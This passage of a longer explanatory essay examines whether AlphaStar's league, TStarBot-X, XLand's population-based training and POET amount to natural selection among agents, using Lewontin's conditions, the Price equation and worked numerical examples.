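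A frozen exploiter has no descendants. The next exploiter does not start from it, so a good early attack found in one run has to be discovered again in the next. Godfrey-Smith's point that a type can take over by reproducing sooner therefore doesn't apply here, because it requires the offspring to reproduce in turn.

Success is still weakly linked to copying. An exploiter that often finishes early produces more frozen players over the 44 days than one that always reaches the time limit, so quick successes are somewhat overrepresented in the league. This link probably weakened during training, because Vinyals and colleagues found that the main exploiters did worse over time. League exploiters face an even harder condition, since they must beat every player in the league, and whether they restart after a copy is saved depends on chance.

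A frozen player that beats the main agent also gets a larger share of its games. In the example with 100 players, the exploiter's share of the main agent's games was 77 per cent while the exploiter was winning and about 4 per cent once the main agent had learned a defence. This resembles frequency-dependent selection, but the player's weights stay the same and there is still only one copy of it, so its share of games measures how much others learn from it.

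The league also does not remove players that lose. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the least exploitable mixture of players at different points in training and found that it consisted mainly of recent ones. One player belonged to the mixture from day 20 until newer agents made it useless five days later. It still stayed in the league, and a main agent that forgot how to beat it would start playing against it again. There was always room for more frozen players, and the twelve learners kept their places regardless of their results.

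The three imitation agents have the most descendants. Every learner starts from one of them, and exploiters reset to them dozens of times. The engineers chose them as the starting point, so they have these descendants without winning a single game in the league. Their weights never change, so there are also no competing variants among them.

Evolutionary terms can be misleading here. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, part of an open-source version of the league, uses the name "mutate" for a restart, which always applies to main exploiters and never to main agents. A biological mutation makes offspring differ from their parent, but this operation erases what the exploiter has learned and gives it the same weights that every earlier exploiter of its race started with. New variation comes from the training that follows, because each run involves different games and opponents.

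### The earlier version: agents with parents

In December 2018 an earlier AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. It played only Protoss, on one map, with fewer restrictions than the later version. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, also titled *AlphaStar*, describes a league that ran for 14 days and added new agents by branching existing ones. The existing agent became a frozen player, and the new one kept learning.

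An agent in this league could therefore have several descendants, which branched from it and began with everything it had learned. The descendants received different objectives. One might have to beat a particular opponent, while another had to beat a range of opponents and build more of a certain unit. The program could adjust these objectives during training.

That provides variation and heredity, but selection also requires successful agents to become parents more often, and DeepMind did not explain in the announcement how it chose the parents. If it branched every agent equally often, or at random, the league had descent but no natural selection. DeepMind did report that risky early attacks gave way to economically stronger strategies. This could have happened because agents that relied on the risky attacks left fewer descendants, or because agents learned to play differently.

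After training ended, DeepMind selected among the agents by drawing the players for the matches from the least exploitable mixture in the league. Like culling, choosing which agents to use does not by itself produce improved descendants.

Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) argue for a much more evolutionary reading in *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*. They describe the January system as Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Agents trained by population-based training (PBT) similarly pass on what they have learned. As Arulkumaran and colleagues describe it, when two agents are compared, the winner's weights replace the loser's, and the loser also receives a slightly altered copy of the winner's training settings.

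If AlphaStar overwrote losing agents with copies of winners, it clearly selected among its agents. But Arulkumaran and colleagues take this overwriting rule from earlier work on population-based training (PBT), which weakens the case that AlphaStar used it. DeepMind's announcement says that the league took ideas from PBT further, and it describes new agents branching from existing ones, with the originals kept. A loser that stays in the league has not lost its place to a winner. "Lamarckian" accurately describes how the new agents inherited learned weights, but this kind of inheritance can occur with or without selection.

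They also call the system competitive co-evolution, since each agent's evaluation depends on a changing population of others. The term fits both versions loosely, because agents keep changing the problems the others face. Strictly, co-evolution means that each population alters the selection acting on another. The January league meets that definition only if success affected branching, and the later league hardly meets it at all.

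Arulkumaran and colleagues' third label is quality diversity, which refers to methods that search for many good solutions of different types. This label fits the January version better than its successor. The January agents had objectives that encouraged different styles, and the final product was a set of complementary players, whereas the later system delivers one network per race. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) also distinguishes self-play, including AlphaStar's league, from quality diversity, because self-play aims at one strong and robust policy and does not try to map all the possible ones.

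According to DeepMind's October announcement, the new league began only with imitation agents, while the January league had also used agents from past experiments. The January agents may therefore have had ancestors whose survival depended on which experiments the researchers chose to continue.

### What later leagues changed

Restarting exploiters keeps them varied, but it has a drawback that grows as the main agents improve. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *TStarBot-X*, their rebuild of AlphaStar's league at Tencent. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned to play only Zerg against Zerg. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks.

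One problem was when to restart the exploiters. Giving them as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per run. With fewer steps, an exploiter restarted from the imitation weights could not catch up with a main agent that had trained continuously, and the gap widened as training went on.

Han and colleagues think that AlphaStar had a milder form of this problem. They point to its published results, in which main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents later in training, and suggest that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Vinyals and colleagues interpret the same decline as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit. Both may be right. An exploiter with a day to train may fail because no weakness is left or because it needs more time to find one, and the win rate alone doesn't show which. League exploiters kept improving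 despite their restarts, so restarting did not rule out progress at DeepMind's scale.

TStarBot-X addressed this by letting exploiters inherit weights from earlier ones. In the simpler of its two methods, an exploiter that finishes a run restarts from the earlier exploiter of its kind that currently has the best win rate against the main agent. If three saved exploiters beat the main agent in 30, 45 and 60 per cent of games, the next run starts with the weights of the one that wins 60 per cent. That exploiter can become the parent of several later runs, and the other two may have no descendants.

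This is selection in the full sense, which AlphaStar's later league lacks. Fitness also depends on the population, because a saved exploiter's win rate falls as the main agent learns to counter it. But the method could fill the league with strong exploiters that used similar strategies, which disrupted the main agent's training.

Han and colleagues therefore used a second method in their main experiment. An exploiter could become a parent only if it had not been one before and won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent. The program chose the qualifying exploiter whose win rate was closest to 50 per cent. In one example, an exploiter was at first too strong to qualify, but it became a parent one period later, when the main agent had improved enough to bring the exploiter's win rate down to 48 per cent. If no exploiter qualified, the new run started from an imitation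 agent.

Under this rule, an exploiter leaves either one direct descendant or none. That is still a difference in fitness, but a successful strategy can't multiply as it would in a clear Darwinian case. The rule also favours opponents whose strength makes them useful for training over the strongest ones.

The final league trained for 57 days and contained 583 agents, including 452 exploiters. Its main agent won all 24 games against two human players at Master level, the rank below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. The exploiters remained competitive with the main agent throughout. The effect of inheritance is harder to isolate, because Han and colleagues introduced it together with exploiters that started from imitation agents specialised in particular strategies. Their separate test of this combination lasted only a week, and the exploiters easily caught up with the main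 agent. This made them ineligible as parents, so most of them restarted much as AlphaStar's do.

Inheritance also tends to reduce variety. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, trained teams for a simulated football game. When each new policy in their population continued from the last one, training was much faster because the policy didn't have to relearn basic skills such as dribbling towards the goal, but the policies played in similar styles. In the early stage, the researchers kept inheritance and gave the policies different rewards to make them less alike. In the later stage, they used a simplified league without league exploiters, in which the main agent continued learning while its exploiter restarted every generation.

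It is also possible to speed up exploiters without changing who inherits from whom. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, looked for a cheaper method because video game studios change their games too often to train agents for weeks. While an exploiter trains, its opponent is a frozen copy of the main agent, which contains an estimate of how much reward it can still expect from any position. The new method uses this estimate to reward the exploiter before the game ends. The reward for a move is

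r − αγ × (the opponent's estimate of its best next move)

where r is the ordinary reward, γ the discount and α a number between 0 and 1. The exploiter does better when it reaches a position that looks bad to its opponent. After the last move, only r remains.

The exploiters learned faster than standard exploiters in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In a boxing game, they did better than agents rewarded only for the final result but worse than agents rewarded for every punch landed. Bairamian and colleagues also report gains in a full league for *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game.

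A main agent's blind spots are the positions it evaluates wrongly, so an exploiter that relied entirely on its opponent's estimates would avoid some of the weaknesses it is supposed to find. In the Connect Four experiment, an agent that relied entirely on the evaluations of an opponent able to look only three moves ahead failed to learn, with an average score of about −0.75. The same approach worked in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent evaluated every position correctly. The Minimax Exploiter itself gave the estimates only a small weight in these simple games, with α between 0.005 and 0.1.

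More recent work searches over program code rather than network weights. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), language models write and revise complete game-playing programs of 500 to 1,700 lines in an evolutionary search. The programs' evaluators evolve along with them, and the search puts extra pressure on each program's weaknesses. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, both measures are meant to keep the pool of opponents challenging. But this search evolves the programs themselves, whereas an AlphaStar main exploiter survives each successful run only as a frozen opponent.

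## What does XLand gain by copying better agents over worse ones?

XLand is a simulated 3D environment in which DeepMind trained agents to play many different games. Its training program regularly overwrites a weak learner with a copy of a stronger one, so a successful agent leaves more descendants, whereas AlphaStar's later league never replaces a losing main agent. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) found that their best agent did about 20 per cent worse without the method that does this copying. Performance fell much more when they removed the program's choice of training tasks. The agents that compete for places in the population never play against one another.

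### Population-based training

XLand copies agents using population-based training (PBT). *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced PBT to improve how engineers choose training settings. These settings affect how well a network learns, but gradient updates don't change them. One example is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Engineers often use random search, training many networks with different settings and keeping the best one. This spends as much computing power on poor settings as on good ones. It also keeps each network's settings fixed, although the best learning rate may change during training.

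PBT also starts with many agents and random settings, but the agents share their progress. Each agent repeats four steps:

1. It trains for a while with its current settings.
2. The program measures its performance.
3. If the agent is doing badly compared with the others, the program replaces its weights and settings with those of a better agent.
4. The program alters the copied settings at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

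One way to choose which agents to replace is to give an agent in the bottom 20 per cent of the population a copy of a random agent from the top 20 per cent. Another is to compare an agent with one random rival and copy the rival only if the rival's last ten results are better by a statistically significant margin. This reduces the risk of copying an agent that just had a few lucky games. But if an agent finds a good way of playing by luck and learns it, its weights preserve the discovery, and copying usefully spreads it to other agents.

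Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit of copying with two learners that must bring two numbers, a and b, to zero. The true score is 1.2 − a² − b², and both learners start with a and b at 0.9. One learner's training improves only a, and the other's only b, so each ends with a score of about 0.4 on its own. If the weaker learner regularly copies the stronger one's numbers, one lineage can accumulate improvements to both a and b, and both learners reach the maximum of 1.2. Copying produced most of the gain in this example, and altering the training settings added only a little.

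In real games, PBT beat random search with the same number of agents and training steps. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, the best agent averaged 106 per cent of human performance with PBT and 93 per cent with random search. The best agent's average was 181 per cent with PBT and 147 per cent with random search on four Atari games, and 39 and 36 per cent on six small StarCraft II exercises. Small populations gained less. In the Atari game Amidar, ten agents trained with PBT did slightly worse than ten trained by random search (1,511 points against 1,742), while 80 did much better (3,018 against 2,055).

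Another experiment, with 20 agents on four DeepMind Lab levels, compared copying weights, copying settings, and copying both. Copying both beat random search on all four levels, copying only the weights on two, and copying only the settings on one. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the combination matters most, although four levels are a small sample.

The researchers also drew the family trees of two populations and found that all the final agents in each descended from a single initial agent. This isn't evidence that the best lineage won. In a population of fixed size, even random copying would eventually leave one common ancestor, because a lineage that has died out cannot return.

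PBT can meet all of Lewontin's conditions even when the agents never play together. In the DeepMind Lab and Atari experiments, each agent played on its own, so its score did not depend on the rest of the population. XLand has multiplayer games, so agents can compete both in the game and for places in the population.

### What the agents do in XLand

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players. The world has floors at different heights, ramps, and objects such as cubes and spheres that players can carry. The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. Each player sees only its own goal. A match lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player receives a reward of 1 for every step in which its goal is met.

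The same rules can produce competition or cooperation. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay unseen, so only one can succeed at a time. If both players want the same two objects side by side, they can help each other.

Training has three nested loops. The fastest is reinforcement learning, which updates each agent's weights every few seconds. The second runs over hours, changing the tasks that agents train on and using PBT to copy better agents over worse ones. The slowest runs over days. It ends a population's training and starts a new generation, which first learns from the best agent of the previous one.

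### How the program chooses tasks

Most random tasks are useless to an agent because they are too easy or too hard. The program tests each candidate task by having the agent play it ten times and a control player that acts at random play it ten times. It uses the task for training only if the task passes three tests:

- The agent seldom reaches a high score, so the task is not too easy.
- The agent usually beats the control player by some margin, so the task is not too hard.
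- The control player's average score is low, so acting at random is not enough.

For instance, the program might require that the agent never score above 450, that it achieve a margin of 2 points in all ten games, and that the control player average no more than 5 points. A task would pass if the agent scored between 60 and 200 and the control player averaged 3. If the agent scored 500 in one game, the program would reject the task as too easy.

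Each agent has its own thresholds for the task filter, and PBT changes them along with the learning rate and another learning setting. Agents in XLand therefore vary in what they practise as well as in how they play. The opponents they face also change with the tasks. From the third generation onward, the filter selected tasks with stronger opponents and more competitive games, although neither was an explicit criterion.

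### How the program chooses agents to copy

The program compares agents on a validation set of tasks they never train on. Because one game may allow 800 points and another only 50, it divides an agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best obtainable score, based on the best mixture of agents known so far. It then compares agents by the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of these results, since an average could hide complete failure in some games behind excellent results in others. A 10th percentile of 0.8 means that the agent reaches at least 80 per cent of the estimated best score in about nine games out of ten.

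One agent can replace another only if it is at least as good at all three percentiles and its total is more than 1 per cent higher. An agent that is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one is said to Pareto dominate the other. Three agents might have these results:

| Agent | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
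| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

A can replace B but not C, because C has a higher median than A. C therefore survives even though its total is the lowest of the three. The rule protects an agent that is unusually good on one measure, which should preserve some variety.

The program looks for such pairs every 100 million steps, about every 33 minutes at the original system's speed. If several pairs qualify, it picks the one with the largest ratio between the totals, so it makes at most one copy each time. The worse agent receives the better agent's weights, settings and current training tasks. Each setting then has a 50 per cent chance of changing. The learning rate, for example, goes up or down by a factor of 1.2. The program does not replace that agent again for at least 250 million steps.

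Copying better agents over worse ones is selection in the full sense. Agents vary, copies at first play like their parents, and agents that do better on the validation set leave more descendants. An agent can gain a descendant only when another agent loses its place.

### Five generations

At the end of each generation, Stooke and colleagues picked the best agent to teach the next. They trained each agent in the new generation to earn reward and also to match the teacher's action probabilities, a technique called distillation. Distillation lasted for the first 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours.

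During the first two generations, agents earned reward for meeting a goal and then for undoing it again, which encouraged them to explore. The fitness score for copying was participation, the share of tasks in which an agent earned any reward at all. From the third generation, agents received ordinary rewards and the program used the three percentiles. On a separate test set of 11,746 tasks, the results were:

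| Agent | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| End of generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100 per cent because the standard on this test set comes from a fixed group of earlier agents. The final agent earned nothing in a few per cent of tasks, and a human could not solve those either. Some of them required the agent to make another player hold an object.

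The researchers also controlled which agents reproduced, as their change of fitness score between the second and third generations shows. Under the first score, an agent that earned a little reward in every game ranked above one that did very well in most games and failed in the rest. After the researchers switched to the three percentiles, the first agent could no longer replace the second, because the second had a higher median.

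Stooke and colleagues tested the parts of their method in a setup similar to the third generation. They compared the best agents' 10th percentiles after 20 billion steps:

| Change | Effect on the best agent |
|---|---|
| Replace PBT with eight agents that have different fixed settings | About 20% worse |
| Also replace the network with a simpler one | About another 30% worse |
| Remove only the task filter | About 65% worse |

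The 20 per cent estimates what repeated copying and adjustment of settings add to training eight agents and choosing the best at the end. The comparison run therefore still included some choice among agents. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because removing PBT also stopped the settings from changing during training.

Starting a new generation also helped. When the researchers kept training the fourth generation, it did worse than the fifth did with the same amount of additional training. Part of the gain therefore came from starting again with a good teacher.

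*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor trained in an extended version of XLand. It lists three key components of its method: a curriculum that guides what the agent learns, a learning algorithm for agents with a large memory, and distillation. Copying between agents is not on the list, so the researchers apparently did not see it as central.

### Agents of the same generation never meet

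During training, agents played only with or against frozen players from previous generations and two trivial players, one that did nothing and one that acted at random. The validation set used the same kinds of player. Learners in the same population therefore never faced each other in training or in the tests that decided which of them to copy.

Within a generation, an agent's test results do not depend on how the other learners play. If one learner discovers a better way to hide, the game doesn't get harder for the others. A copy of that learner may still replace one of them, just as a resistant bacterium can displace susceptible ones without affecting how fast they divide.

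The results depend on earlier generations. Each generation's best agent joined the pool of opponents and partners used in training and validation, and helped set the standard for scores. Success in the third generation could therefore make the tests harder for the fourth. But the third had already finished training, so the fourth could not affect it, and this one-way influence was not strictly co-evolution.

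XLand's agents improved at hide and seek in a way that could easily be mistaken for co-evolution. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the final generation's agent at different points in training and played every pair against each other in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking. Progress also seemed to alternate between the two skills. For a time, the best hider was a later and later copy while the best seeker remained an early one, and then the pattern reversed. This resembled an arms race even though none of these copies had trained against any other and hide and seek was not among the training games. The researchers think the agents acquired the skills in other tasks.

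The same 13 copies played a version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both lose out if both try to dominate. As training progressed, agents cooperated more against copies of themselves, but more often dominated versions from much earlier in training. In another game, they increasingly chose an object that the other player did not want, even though this did not generally increase their reward. Selection among agents may have contributed to these habits, but no agent gained descendants by beating another learner at these games.

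### Separating selection from learning

The 20 per cent figure compares whole training runs, but the Price equation can show what a single round of copying contributes if the trait z is an agent's score. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the covariance term, Cov(w, z), selection and the other term, E(w × Δz), transmission. Learning appears in the transmission term.

Suppose four agents score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program overwrites the worst with a copy of the best, and every agent then gains 0.5 by learning.

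| Score z | Descendants w | w × z | Gain Δz | w × Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Average: 2.5** | **1** | **3.25** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 3.25 − 2.5 = 0.75. Selection raises the average score by 0.75 and transmission raises it by another 0.5, taking it from 2.5 to 3.75.

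For AlphaStar's three main agents, by contrast, w is always 1, so the selection term is zero whatever their scores.

Copying also stops raising the average score once all agents score the same, unless something creates new differences. In the example without learning, the scores go from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 2, 3, 4, then to 4, 4, 3, 4, and finally to 4, 4, 4, 4. The three rounds raise the average by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The best score is 4 throughout, so an engineer who wants one good agent has gained nothing yet.

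Copying better agents over worse ones helps later, when the copies continue learning. Suppose only an agent that already scores 4 can make an important discovery, and each such agent has a 12.5 per cent chance of making it in the next few hours. If there are eight such agents and they learn independently, the chance that at least one makes the discovery is about 66 per cent. In the Price equation, the discovery falls under the transmission term, even though copying made it much more likely. The selection term can therefore understate how much selection contributes to the final agent.

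The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, and Gardner stresses that it does not predict change. Some critics have called it vacuous because it is an identity, but he replies that it is still useful as a general definition of selection. For XLand, researchers can use the equation to divide up the gain after a run, but they need an experiment, such as the run without PBT, to show what would have happened otherwise.

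The division can also depend on how one writes the equation. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version that pairs fitness with the offspring's trait instead of the parent's:

change in average z = Cov(w, z′) + E(z′ − z)

where z′ is the average score of an agent's descendants. If all four agents learn the same amount, both versions give 0.75 to selection. Suppose instead that each agent's learning adds 20 per cent to its score, so that better agents also gain more. The average then rises by 1.4. The first version attributes 0.75 of this to selection and 0.65 to transmission, and the second attributes 0.9 to selection and 0.5 to transmission. The agents and their descendants are the same in both cases. XLand's better agents may well have learned faster, since they also had settings and tasks that suited them, so no single number would be the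 true contribution of selection.

Frank (2025) argues in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that natural selection and most learning algorithms share one mathematical structure, which is a deeper objection to separating the two. The selection term is the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, or 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 in the example. A basic gradient update also multiplies a slope, the gradient, by the step size. Frank shows that as the variation in a population shrinks towards a single set of weights, the slope becomes a gradient and a measure of the geometry of the weights replaces the variance.

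This explains why selection and learning can improve agents in similar ways, but it does not mean that AlphaStar's main agents have differential fitness. Frank also distinguishes methods in which changing frequencies in a population determine these quantities from methods in which something else does. A main agent's gradient comes from its own games, and the engineers choose the step size.

The direction of transmission also differs from that in nature. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, notes that most biological mutations reduce fitness, so selection has to counteract them. In XLand, learning usually raises the same score that selection favours, so the two work together. Harris models future AI systems that design their successors while people decide which ones receive computing power. In that model, an AI's long-run success depends on how well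 its later descendants do, which may not be clear from its immediate fitness. PBT has a similar weakness, as Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge when they call it greedy. It may discard an agent that is behind now but would have overtaken the others with more training.

### Inheriting what a parent has learned

Inheritance in PBT is Lamarckian, because a copy starts with everything its parent has learned. Jaderberg and colleagues compare PBT with earlier Lamarckian algorithms, in which networks inherited learned weights while evolution changed their settings. XLand's agents likewise inherit weights, which change mainly through learning, and settings, which change at random. Only the changes in settings resemble genetic mutation.

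Lamarckian inheritance can make selection more effective by preserving differences that would otherwise disappear. Suppose the four agents with scores of 1 to 4 started with the same weights and settings, and differed only because some had more useful experiences in training. If every descendant started from those initial weights, its expected score after training would be 2.5, whoever its parent was. In the Price equation, selection would still add 0.75, but transmission would subtract 0.75, and the population would not improve. If the descendants inherit the learned weights, the whole gain remains.

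Copying also saves time, because a copy in XLand immediately plays as well as its parent, whereas an agent in a new generation spends about 22 hours learning with the help of its teacher. Distillation from the teacher passes on behaviour without copying weights, so it also works when the new agents have a different network design. It is closer to teaching than to biological inheritance. It still involves strong selection, because one agent teaches the whole next generation, which therefore starts with less variety.

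### How much information selection adds

Choosing one of N agents provides at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Choosing the best of eight agents therefore provides at most 3 bits, the equivalent of three such answers. If XLand's population had eight agents, as the comparison run without PBT did, choosing which of the other seven to overwrite would add at most 2.8 bits.

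That gives less than 6 bits every 100 million steps. Over 20 billion steps, all the copying decisions would provide fewer than 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, about the length of a short text message. In the same period, each agent receives 20 billion rewards of 0 or 1. Even if nearly all of those rewards are predictable and therefore uninformative, they still provide far more information than the copying decisions.

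The bound limits the information in each choice, but the resulting gain in score can be large or small. Copying an agent that scores 100 over one that scores 0 uses one bit and raises their average score by 50 points. Copying an agent that scores 51 over one that scores 50 also uses one bit, but raises the average by only half a point. The copied network can contain millions of weights, but the agent learned them in its own training, and selection only determined where they were copied. One bit is the maximum, and the choice provides less information if one agent was almost certain to win or if luck decided the result.

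Selection provides only a few bits of information, but they can reflect something the reward does not measure. Gradient updates improve an agent's expected reward on its current training tasks. They do not directly improve its 10th-percentile score on tasks it has never practised, or show whether its task filter is too strict. PBT can use a measure like that percentile because it only needs to compare agents. Jaderberg and colleagues designed it partly for this purpose, since the score that engineers care about often differs from the one a network can learn from directly. In DeepMind's work on the game Capture the Flag, PBT even altered the agents' own rewards.

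## What competes with what in POET?

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) wanted to find out whether an algorithm could keep inventing new problems while it learned to solve them. POET keeps a list of obstacle courses, each with its own agent. The agents compete for places on this list without ever meeting, and the courses reproduce as well. POET has no common test like the set of validation tasks that XLand uses to choose which agents to copy.

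### Courses and walkers

Each agent controls a simulated two-legged robot that walks from left to right across a two-dimensional course. Its network takes in 24 numbers, such as joint angles and distances to the ground ahead, and drives motors in the hips and knees. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for tilting or using force. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. An agent solves a course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

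A course is a short list of numbers that set the roughness of the ground, the width of gaps, the height of stumps, and the height and number of stairs. A mutation changes some of these numbers slightly, for example by raising the maximum stump height by 0.2.

POET starts with a flat course and an untrained agent. It then repeats three operations, the first and third only at intervals:

1. It makes mutated copies of courses whose agents score at least 200, and admits a few of them to the list. The list holds 20 courses. When it overflows, POET removes the oldest courses along with their agents.
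2. It trains every agent on its own course.
3. It tries every agent on every other course. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident. Wang and colleagues call this a transfer.

### Evolution strategies

POET trains its agents with evolution strategies (ES), which estimate a gradient by trial and error. The program makes 512 copies of an agent, adds random noise to the weights of each, and runs them all on the course. It then shifts the original weights towards the copies that did well. The shift is

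α × (1 / nσ) × Σ Eᵢεᵢ

where α is the learning rate, n the number of copies, σ the size of the noise, εᵢ the random noise in copy i before scaling by σ, and Eᵢ that copy's score.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 1.0, and the program tries 1.1 and 0.9. Here σ is 0.1 and the noise values are +1 and −1. If the copies score 60 and 40, the estimated gradient is (60 − 40) / (2 × 0.1) = 100. A higher weight gives a higher score, so the program raises the weight a little.

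This resembles selection among 512 mutants. On average, the shift is proportional to the covariance between the copies' weights and their scores, which is also the form of the selection term in the Price equation. But the program combines the copies' results into one new set of weights, discards all 512 and makes the next 512 from that single set. No new copy has a particular old copy as its parent, so Lewontin's condition of heredity fails. Wang and colleagues also point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm could replace ES. If POET is Darwinian, it is because of how it treats its courses and the places on its list.

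### One course through a full cycle

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent on a flat course learned to move forward in a crouch, which works well enough there. At iteration 400, POET mutated the course into one with small stumps and copied the crouching agent to it.

A new course must pass a minimal criterion, a test only of whether something is good enough. In POET, the agent's score on the new course must lie between 50 and 300. POET would have rejected the stump course as too hard if the crouching agent had scored 20 on it, or as too easy if the agent had scored 320. POET also tries the other agents on a promising new course, assigns the best of them to it, and checks the criterion again.

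POET generates 512 candidate courses at a time, so more may pass than it has room for. The paper is inconsistent about which ones get in. In its general description and pseudocode, POET admits the most novel courses first, but in its account of the experiments, POET admits those with the lowest scores first. A course's novelty is the average difference between its numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.

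On the new course, the crouching agent often stumbled, but after several hundred iterations of training, its descendant stood up and jumped over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tried this descendant on the old flat course, where it beat the crouching agent and took its place. After further training, the standing agent scored 349 on flat ground, while a crouching agent with the same amount of training and no transfers scored 309.

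Once the list is full, POET makes room for new courses by removing the flat course, which is the oldest, however well its agent walks. It removes the agent too, and the agent's lineage continues only if it has copies or descendants on other courses.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Wang and colleagues used ES alone to train new agents directly on each of five courses that POET had solved. The best score in any of these runs was 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The agents typically learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

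The researchers also built a curriculum by hand that started with flat ground and gradually made the obstacles harder until they matched one of POET's courses. The agent moved to the next step each time it scored 200. The researchers grouped the target courses by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often worked for courses that met one threshold, but it fell well short on those that met two or three.

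Both comparisons use targets that POET had already solved, which gives it an advantage. POET didn't have to solve a course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching one. The curriculum's computing budget also covered only the training along the line of courses that led to the target, although POET was training other agents at the same time, some of which might have been needed later. The experiments are good evidence that POET finds skills that are hard to reach directly, but weaker evidence that it would learn a particular skill efficiently.

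Transfers appear to be essential. In each of three runs, POET tested about 19,000 times whether to replace a resident, and about half of these tests led to a replacement. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfers, it solved no courses that met all three thresholds.

### Enhanced POET

A replacement rate of one half suggested that many visitors were winning by luck. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) therefore made the test stricter. Originally, a visitor could win either immediately or after one training step on the new course. Now it has to win both times, against the best of the resident's last five scores. The share of residents replaced fell from 50 to 22 per cent, and POET produced equally difficult and varied courses with about 80 per cent of the computation. Much of the original turnover was therefore probably closer to drift than to selection.

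Enhanced POET also measures novelty by comparing how agents rank on each course, instead of comparing the numbers that describe the courses. Engineers have to choose those numbers for each new kind of problem, and a large difference in them may hardly matter to a walker. To compare rankings, Enhanced POET tests all current and past agents on each course, limits very high and very low scores, and converts the ranks to a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

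Suppose agents A, B and C come first, second and third on flat ground. On a slightly rougher course, all three do worse but finish in the same order, so the distance between the two courses is zero. On a course with high stumps, the order reverses. C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but lets it clear the stumps. On a scale where ranks run from −0.5 to 0.5, the ranks of A and C have each changed by 1 and B's by 0, so the distance from flat ground is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. The stumps count as a new kind of challenge because they favour a different agent.

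On the original courses, this measure needed 82 per cent more computation than the hand-designed one to get the same results. But it also works for courses that can't be described by a short list of numbers. Enhanced POET generates its terrain with a small evolving network that sets the height of the ground at each point and can in theory produce any landscape.

Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that POET eventually solved. In the original version, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations as POET ran out of new combinations of obstacles. In the enhanced version, with room for 40 courses, the count was still rising at 60,000 iterations. They also repeated the comparison with direct training, adding a second learning algorithm and counting transfer attempts in the computing budget.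 Neither algorithm could solve the courses sampled from the last tenth of POET's runs.

### What later work has done with POET

Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, studied a version of POET for a maze game in which the player must carry a key to a door while being chased by monsters. They sorted the levels into kinds after each run and found that most transfers took place between levels of the same kind. Transfers between kinds were rarer but still seemed important. The researchers report that, in the runs with a minimal criterion, between 39 and 75 per cent of solved levels required a transfer between kinds. But they calculated this from records of which levels had received agents through such transfers, and did not test it by blocking them.

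One case from Dharna and colleagues resembles the walker that stood up. A level remained unsolved until it received an agent from its offspring, a nearly identical level with a monster moved into the player's path. The agent solved the parent level but never the harder one it had trained on. They compare such cases to exaptation, in which a trait that evolved in one context becomes useful in another.

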